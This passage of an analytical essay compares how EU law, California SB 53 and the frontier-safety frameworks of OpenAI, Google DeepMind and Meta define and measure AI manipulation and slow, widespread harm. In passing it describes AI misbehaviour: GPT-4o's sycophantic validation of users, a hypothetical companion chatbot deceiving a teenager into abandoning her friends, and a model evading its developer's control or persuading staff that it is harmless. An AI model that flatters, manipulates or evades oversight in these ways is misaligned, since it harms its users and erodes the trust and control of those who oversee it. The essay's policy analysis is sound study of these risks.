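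This changes when the severity threshold applies. Suppose a companion chatbot gradually deceives a lonely teenager into giving up her friends. Varshney and Alemzadeh's threshold could exclude each message as trivial. Under the recital, a regulator can consider several months of messages together before deciding whether the harm is significant. Unlike under the election entry, the company doesn't need to have intended the harm.

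Whether regulators can add up harm across people is less certain. The recital mentions significant harm to "groups of persons", so a regulator could argue that a small loss for each of ten million children is a significant harm to children as a group. A company would reply that no child had suffered significant harm.

An ordinary feed may not meet the other conditions. Autoplay is visible and familiar, and under the recital, common and lawful commercial practices are not manipulative in themselves. A case about children would be easier to make because the ban on exploiting age doesn't require a hidden technique.

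Partly in response to "nudification" apps, the 2026 amendments added a simpler ban on systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to a general image generator if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A regulator investigating a tool like Grok under this ban would have to examine its design and safeguards, but wouldn't need to grade the severity of each image or show how many people the tool had harmed.

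### Powerful models and the Code of Practice

A chatbot can come under stricter rules through the general-purpose model it runs on, meaning a model that can perform a wide range of tasks. The Act classes the most capable of these models as posing "systemic risk". It defines this as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and can spread at scale through the products built on the model. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU because of the model's reach or its foreseeable effects on public health, safety, rights or society.

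That last condition fits errors that many products share. If one model gives a wrong polling date, every assistant that runs on it may repeat the mistake. Assessors reviewing the model could consider all of these errors together, but if they reviewed each assistant separately, they would treat each error as minor.

The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common approximation is

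training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the pieces of text it learned from. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the line. Half as many parameters would put it under.

Training compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, but it doesn't directly measure how many people use it. A companion app with 50 million users could run on a model well below the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model, and it considers the number of users when deciding. It can't designate software that only predicts clicks, however many people use it, because that software isn't a general-purpose model.

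Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, try to provoke dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and protect the models against theft. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; large cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs".

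Harmful manipulation is the risk most likely to involve many small effects, for example if a government used a chatbot to nudge millions of voters. But the word "strategic" in its description suggests that somebody is pursuing an aim. OpenAI didn't plan for GPT-4o to validate users' doubts and anger, so the sycophantic update fits the description poorly.

The Code also requires signatories to look for other systemic risks, and its examples include risks to public mental health. Sycophancy would fit better under that heading. However, each company decides whether such a risk is systemic, defines its own risk tiers and chooses which tier is acceptable, much as platforms do under the DSA. This leaves a lot of room for disagreement about manipulation. Before the Code appeared, OpenAI had already removed manipulation, which it called persuasion, from its own list of severe risks.

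### What applies in December 2026

The 2026 amendments delayed the high-risk rules, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Rules | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| Original bans, including manipulation and exploitation | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models released since August 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
| Telling people they are talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 |
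| Marking synthetic content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for generators already on the market |
| New bans on sexual images | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models released earlier | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission (2025) gives the later date for older general-purpose models. For newer ones, companies had a year to comply before enforcement began in August 2026, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025).

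The delay doesn't affect ordinary feeds, which aren't on the high-risk list, but it gives recommenders that target job advertisements another year before the high-risk duties apply. Those already on the market by then can remain exempt until their design changes significantly, unless they are intended for public authorities. Because recommenders keep learning from new clicks, one could treat applicants quite differently by 2030 while its owner claimed its design hadn't changed.

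## OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its severe-risk list

In December 2023, before the EU's Code of Practice asked companies to assess harmful manipulation, OpenAI listed persuasion among four potentially catastrophic risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act on their own. It took persuasion off the list in April 2025. The criteria it adopted that year could exclude many slow, widespread harms, although the policy was never about recommender feeds.

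### The 2023 scale

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded a model's persuasive power by comparing it with what people can do.

| Level | The model persuades as well as | Why OpenAI drew the line there |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A poor-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little effect |
| Medium | A typical newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with an average person | It would help scammers, election campaigns and biased journalists |
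| High | A "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Nobody alive, since it could get almost anyone to act against their own interest | It could be a weapon for controlling states |

OpenAI could release a model only if the model was rated Medium or lower after safeguards, and could continue developing one only if it was rated High or lower. OpenAI called these levels speculative.

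OpenAI reasoned that strongly persuasive content usually takes a lot of human effort, such as a long conversation with one voter, but a model could produce anything up to its own level of persuasiveness at almost no cost. This is an argument about volume, yet OpenAI's risk levels measured only how convincing the content was. Suppose, with invented figures, that a Medium model's message changes one mind in 1,000 and reaches 100 million people, while a High model's message changes one mind in 10 and reaches 100,000. The Medium model changes 100,000 minds and the High model 10,000, but OpenAI's rule would have stopped only the High model. So even while OpenAI tracked persuasion, its policy gave little weight to small effects on many people.

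### A very high bar

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economy loses hundreds of billions of dollars.

The definition sets no time limit and doesn't require a single accident, so in principle it can include diffuse harm. If ChatGPT cost each of its 900 million weekly users about $220, the total would be roughly $200 billion. But the definition leaves out most harms that don't kill, maim or cost money. In the earlier invented example, a feed took nine hours of healthy life from each of 100 million users, about 100,000 years in total. Even at a generous $100,000 per healthy year, the loss would be $10 billion, a twentieth of $200 billion, and OpenAI might not count lost health as economic damage.

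To decide which of a model's abilities to track, OpenAI applies five criteria, and the risk has to meet all of them.

| Criterion | What it requires | Does persuasion meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can describe how AI would lead to the severe harm | Probably |
| Measurable | Tests of the model closely track the potential for that harm | Doubtful |
| Severe | There is a believable route to harm on the scale above | For mass violence, yes; for everyday influence, doubtful |
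| Net new | Nobody could have done it with the tools of 2021, at that scale or cost | Depends how one describes the outcome |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly put it right | Disputed |

OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion failed. It wrote that such risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and referred in the same sentence to its definition of severe harm. It also left persuasion out of its "Research Categories", a second list for abilities that fail the five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to that list in the same revision.

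### Persuasion under the five criteria

The Myanmar military's secret hate campaign on Facebook makes it hard to argue that persuasion fails OpenAI's criteria for plausibility and severity. An army with a capable chatbot could run a similar campaign with fewer people. The criteria require a plausible threat, not proof of how many deaths Facebook caused.

Measurement is a more serious difficulty. Researchers can measure whether a model changes minds, as Costello, Pennycook and Rand did with conspiracy theories. In a study published in March 2026, Google DeepMind randomly assigned people to an AI or a non-AI baseline, and recorded their actions and their attitudes before and after. But OpenAI wants tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, and a shift in attitudes is weak evidence that a model could cause thousands of deaths. Its biological tests track severe harm more closely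 because they cover each stage from conceiving a weapon to releasing it. The link between test and outcome is even weaker for a harm that builds up over months.

Whether a harm counts as "net new" can depend on cost. Suppose a campaign wants a 15-minute conversation with each of ten million voters. At $20 an hour, human canvassers would cost $50 million. If a chatbot could do it for two cents per voter, the bill would be $200,000, and groups that could never have afforded such a campaign in 2021 could run one. Described this way, mass persuasion counts as net new. But the criterion excludes any harm that feeds were already causing in 2021, however large, and it might also exclude a chatbot that made such a harm a tenth worse. The criterion is useful for identifying what a new model adds, but it is a poor measure of how much harm people are suffering.

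The last criterion deals with speed and repair:

| | Someone can put it right | Nobody can put it right |
|---|---|---|
| People feel it at once | Included | Included |
| It builds up slowly | Excluded | Included |

A slow harm is therefore excluded only if someone can repair it, and that can depend on whether its effects are assessed separately or together. If ChatGPT's replies caused 12 extra deaths a week among users in crisis, as supposed earlier, the total would pass 2,000, enough for "thousands", in a little over three years. Each death is immediate and permanent, so the criterion seems to include them. But if all the deaths are assessed as one outcome, it seems fixable, because OpenAI could change the model after the first few and the rest would not be inevitable. An analyst who took this second view would exclude the risk even if nobody had noticed the problem.

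### Would persuaded people want a remedy?

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the fifth criterion is the only technical ground for dropping persuasion. He accepts that a company can reasonably leave out a harm that people can deal with after it starts, which is the criterion's purpose. But he objects that people may not try to undo persuasion, "because you (and others) would be persuaded not to". Unlike someone who catches a disease and generally wants a cure, someone who has adopted a new belief usually thinks it is true.

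This seems right for a model at the old Critical level. If a model could convince almost anyone of almost anything, it could convince its users, and perhaps OpenAI's own staff, that it was harmless. Mowshowitz thinks the problem begins well below that level, where the evidence is mixed. In Ibrahim's experiment, the sycophantic chatbot was the one most people wanted to keep talking to, which suggests that users won't always object to a model that influences them badly. On the other hand, the chatbot in Costello's experiment weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, although they had agreed to take part and the chatbot had been set up to argue with them.

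Some people in a society will also be unpersuaded by a given message, and they can publish rebuttals, go to court or vote the other way. That protection is weaker if most of the country uses one company's model, or if the model persuades people who would have to respond.

Mowshowitz also regrets that OpenAI no longer treats "unknown unknowns" as a separate risk category. In 2023 the company promised to keep searching for dangers it had not yet identified, while the new version of its framework mainly covers threats that people can already describe. This change makes OpenAI especially likely to miss slow harms, because people may recognise them only after years of use.

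### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI explained the removal by saying that it set a high bar so that the most serious risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. It also believes that many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". As examples, it cited its work on C2PA, an industry standard for recording where an image or video came from, and its support for state laws on labelling AI content.

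The first reason is sound but limited. Staff who have to decide whether a model could help someone make a pandemic virus shouldn't spend that meeting discussing how it flatters users. The second is less convincing. A label can show viewers that a photograph is synthetic, but it does little about a chatbot that persuades by argument or flattery. Even if society as a whole is responsible for the remedy, OpenAI is well placed to measure how persuasive a model is before releasing it.

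According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI now handles persuasion through the rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would stop assessing models for persuasion risk before release.

Interviewees disagreed about whether removing persuasion from the list was wise. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics, argued that persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children, people who know little about AI, and people living under authoritarian governments. An average across all users would hide the danger to these groups. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies were lowering the priority of risks just as their models were getting closer to posing them. A safety researcher from outside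 OpenAI, who asked not to be named, thought the change was reasonable. He considered persuasion vaguer than a chemical attack and hard to evaluate before release.

OpenAI began rolling out the sycophantic version of GPT-4o nine days after it published the new framework, but it would be unfair to blame the framework for the release. The 2023 scale measured how well a model could persuade people, and a model can flatter and agree with its users without being especially good at changing their minds. OpenAI's 2025 plans for persuasion would not have caught the fault either, because they concentrated on people who misuse its products.

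### Manipulation returns without a grade

OpenAI again lists manipulation as a risk in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its obligations under California law and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework covers the same four risks as the Code, one of which is harmful manipulation. OpenAI continues to use the Preparedness Framework alongside it as its own approach to the most serious dangers.

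OpenAI estimates severity and probability for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and sorts models into three tiers for each. It has no tiers for manipulation and says it is "still in the early stages of developing an approach". It argues that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand, because many of the risks come from influence operations, or organised campaigns to sway opinion.

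Monitoring suits that kind of threat. Investigators can look for hundreds of accounts that ask for similar political posts, a pattern that no test of the model alone would reveal. Monitoring is less suited to detecting a model that gradually makes its users more suspicious of their friends, because no account is breaking a rule.

OpenAI published a four-level scale for persuasion in 2023, though it now calls manipulation a new area for this kind of assessment. That scale was rough, and the company may have good reasons not to revive it. But OpenAI says it decides whether to accept a remaining risk by reviewing the tiers for each category. Without tiers for manipulation, outsiders can't tell what result would lead the company to hold a model back.

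### California's single incident

Some of the wording in OpenAI's legal framework comes from California. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". The harm must involve more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, and it must arise from a "single incident". The model must also have done one of three things:

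- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The figures are far lower than OpenAI's, but the single-incident rule excludes harms that OpenAI's definition of severe harm could include. Twelve deaths a week among ChatGPT users would be separate incidents, each far below the threshold of 50 deaths, and their total would not count. Manipulation isn't on the list of conduct either. If a government used a chatbot to incite a massacre that killed 1,000 people, the risk would normally fall outside this narrower definition, even though the massacre was one event.

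An earlier draft was broader in that it covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", though it set the number of people at 100, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Suppose an unsupervised AI agent cheated ten million people out of $150 each. The loss would be $1.5 billion, and the fraud would easily count as a scheme. Under the final wording, the company could argue that there had been ten million incidents of $150.

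The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, says that legislators narrowed several definitions to address opponents' concerns. It doesn't explain why they removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct". The governor had vetoed a more demanding bill the year before, so the sponsors had reason to compromise. The law is mainly about disclosure, and a precise definition helps companies know what they must disclose. That is a reasonable aim for a statute, but it is not evidence of how serious the excluded harms are.

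### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) calls a harm severe if an incident is consequential enough to "significantly harm humanity". It leaves the exact threshold to society, but adds that "any harm that happens regularly is not a severe harm". For example, it doesn't count a fatal crash involving a self-driving car as severe, because human drivers regularly have fatal crashes.

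Although road crashes kill more than a million people a year, Shah and colleagues sort harms by how people can learn to prevent them rather than by total deaths. For most risks they recommend "observe and mitigate", in which a company releases a product in stages, watches what goes wrong and adds safeguards for the problems it finds. They warn that rules made too early can sacrifice benefits without making anyone safer. Severe harms have to be prevented before the first one happens, just as Manhattan Project scientists had to calculate in advance that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

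This approach works for car crashes because people notice and report them. Shah and colleagues suggest monitoring, incident reports and bug bounties, but these would probably miss a loss of nine hours of health per user. A harm can therefore receive no precautions in advance because it is ordinary, and then go unnoticed because its effect on each person is so small.

Google DeepMind, however, still includes manipulation on its own list. It added a threshold for manipulation in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025) and retained it in the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026). A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts over its interactions with people, and if this could reasonably result in additional expected harm on a severe scale. The company would need a safety case before releasing such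 a model.

Google DeepMind also considers manipulation slower than other dangers. It cites the "lower velocity of harm" and society's ability to defend itself as reasons not to recommend costlier security against theft of the model, though the level it recommends is still the same as for biological weapons and cyberattacks. This seems a better use of speed than OpenAI's fifth criterion, because a slow harm can justify a different safeguard and still be assessed. However, DeepMind's manipulation threshold is exploratory and applies only to people misusing a model, so it would not cover a model that misleads users when nobody intends it to.

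OpenAI borrowed part of its test from Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025), published two months earlier. Meta required a risk to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI added "measurable" and replaced "catastrophic" with its own definition of severe harm. Meta wanted a policy it could put into practice and use to make decisions based on evidence. The framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Its successor, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds loss of control but not manipulation. Meta says it assesses other risks elsewhere.

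| Policy or law | Harm it covers | What it counts | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | A total, with no time limit stated | Removed |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Severe harm, including over 50 deaths or $1 billion | A single incident, for those figures | Listed, without tiers |
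| California, SB 53 | Over 50 killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | A single incident | Not listed |
| Google DeepMind | Significant harm to humanity, with no exact threshold | An incident | Exploratory threshold |
| Meta, version 1.1 | Large-scale, devastating effects | A catastrophic outcome | Not listed |

### Small harms that add up to a catastrophe

All these policies treat catastrophes and everyday harms as separate problems. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh disputes that separation in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as an uncontrollable superintelligence seizing power, with an "accumulative" one. In the second kind, many smaller harms, including manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and economic disruption, worsen one another and gradually weaken a society until a shock it would once have survived causes irreversible collapse.

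A simple model shows how this could work. Let *D* be the damage to institutions such as courts, newspapers and electoral offices. AI adds *s* units a year, and people repair a share *r* of the existing damage:

next year's *D* = (1 − *r*) × *D* + *s*

The damage settles at *s*/*r*, where *s* is the new damage each year and *r* is the share of old damage repaired each year. With 10 new units a year and half of the old damage repaired, it stays at 20. If distrust then makes repair harder and *r* falls to 0.1, the damage climbs towards 100. A society that collapses at 60 would do so in the seventh year. AI still adds only 10 units that year, so a regulator who assessed each year's new damage separately would see no change.

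A collapse of this kind would be irremediable, so it would meet OpenAI's fifth criterion. It would probably fail the criteria for plausibility and measurability, because no single model ability leads to it and no test before release could track it. Shah and colleagues also exclude such dangers. They classify them as structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, and say that each may need its own approach, often with new institutions that no developer can build alone.

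Kasirzadeh gives a good reason not to assume that small harms stay small, but she doesn't show that they are accumulating now. The model's outcome depends entirely on *r*, which nobody has measured. Societies tend to adapt to new technologies, which would raise *r*. If any minor harm could count as a step towards collapse, a company would have no way to decide which harms to act on.

### The case for a short list

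That last problem is one of the better arguments for narrow policies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) presents the industry's case that some risks warrant unusual measures because their effects would be large, there is a credible path to extreme harm, and the damage could be instantaneous or irreversible. A policy that can stop a company from releasing its best model is also expensive to follow. If it covered every harm in this report, managers would be under pressure to set thresholds so high that none ever applied.

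A company can also block a launch for reasons that aren't on its severe-risk list. OpenAI promised to block launches over sycophancy, but only after the GPT-4o update had reached the public. A harm that grew slowly might never prompt a similar promise.

Google DeepMind's framework offers a possible middle course. In 2026 the company added "tracked" levels for abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm, with lighter requirements than its main thresholds. It has set these levels for weapons and for models that might undermine human control, and says it may add others. A tracked level for manipulation could require a company to follow a sample of consenting users for several months and publish the results, without treating every change in their beliefs as a potential catastrophe.
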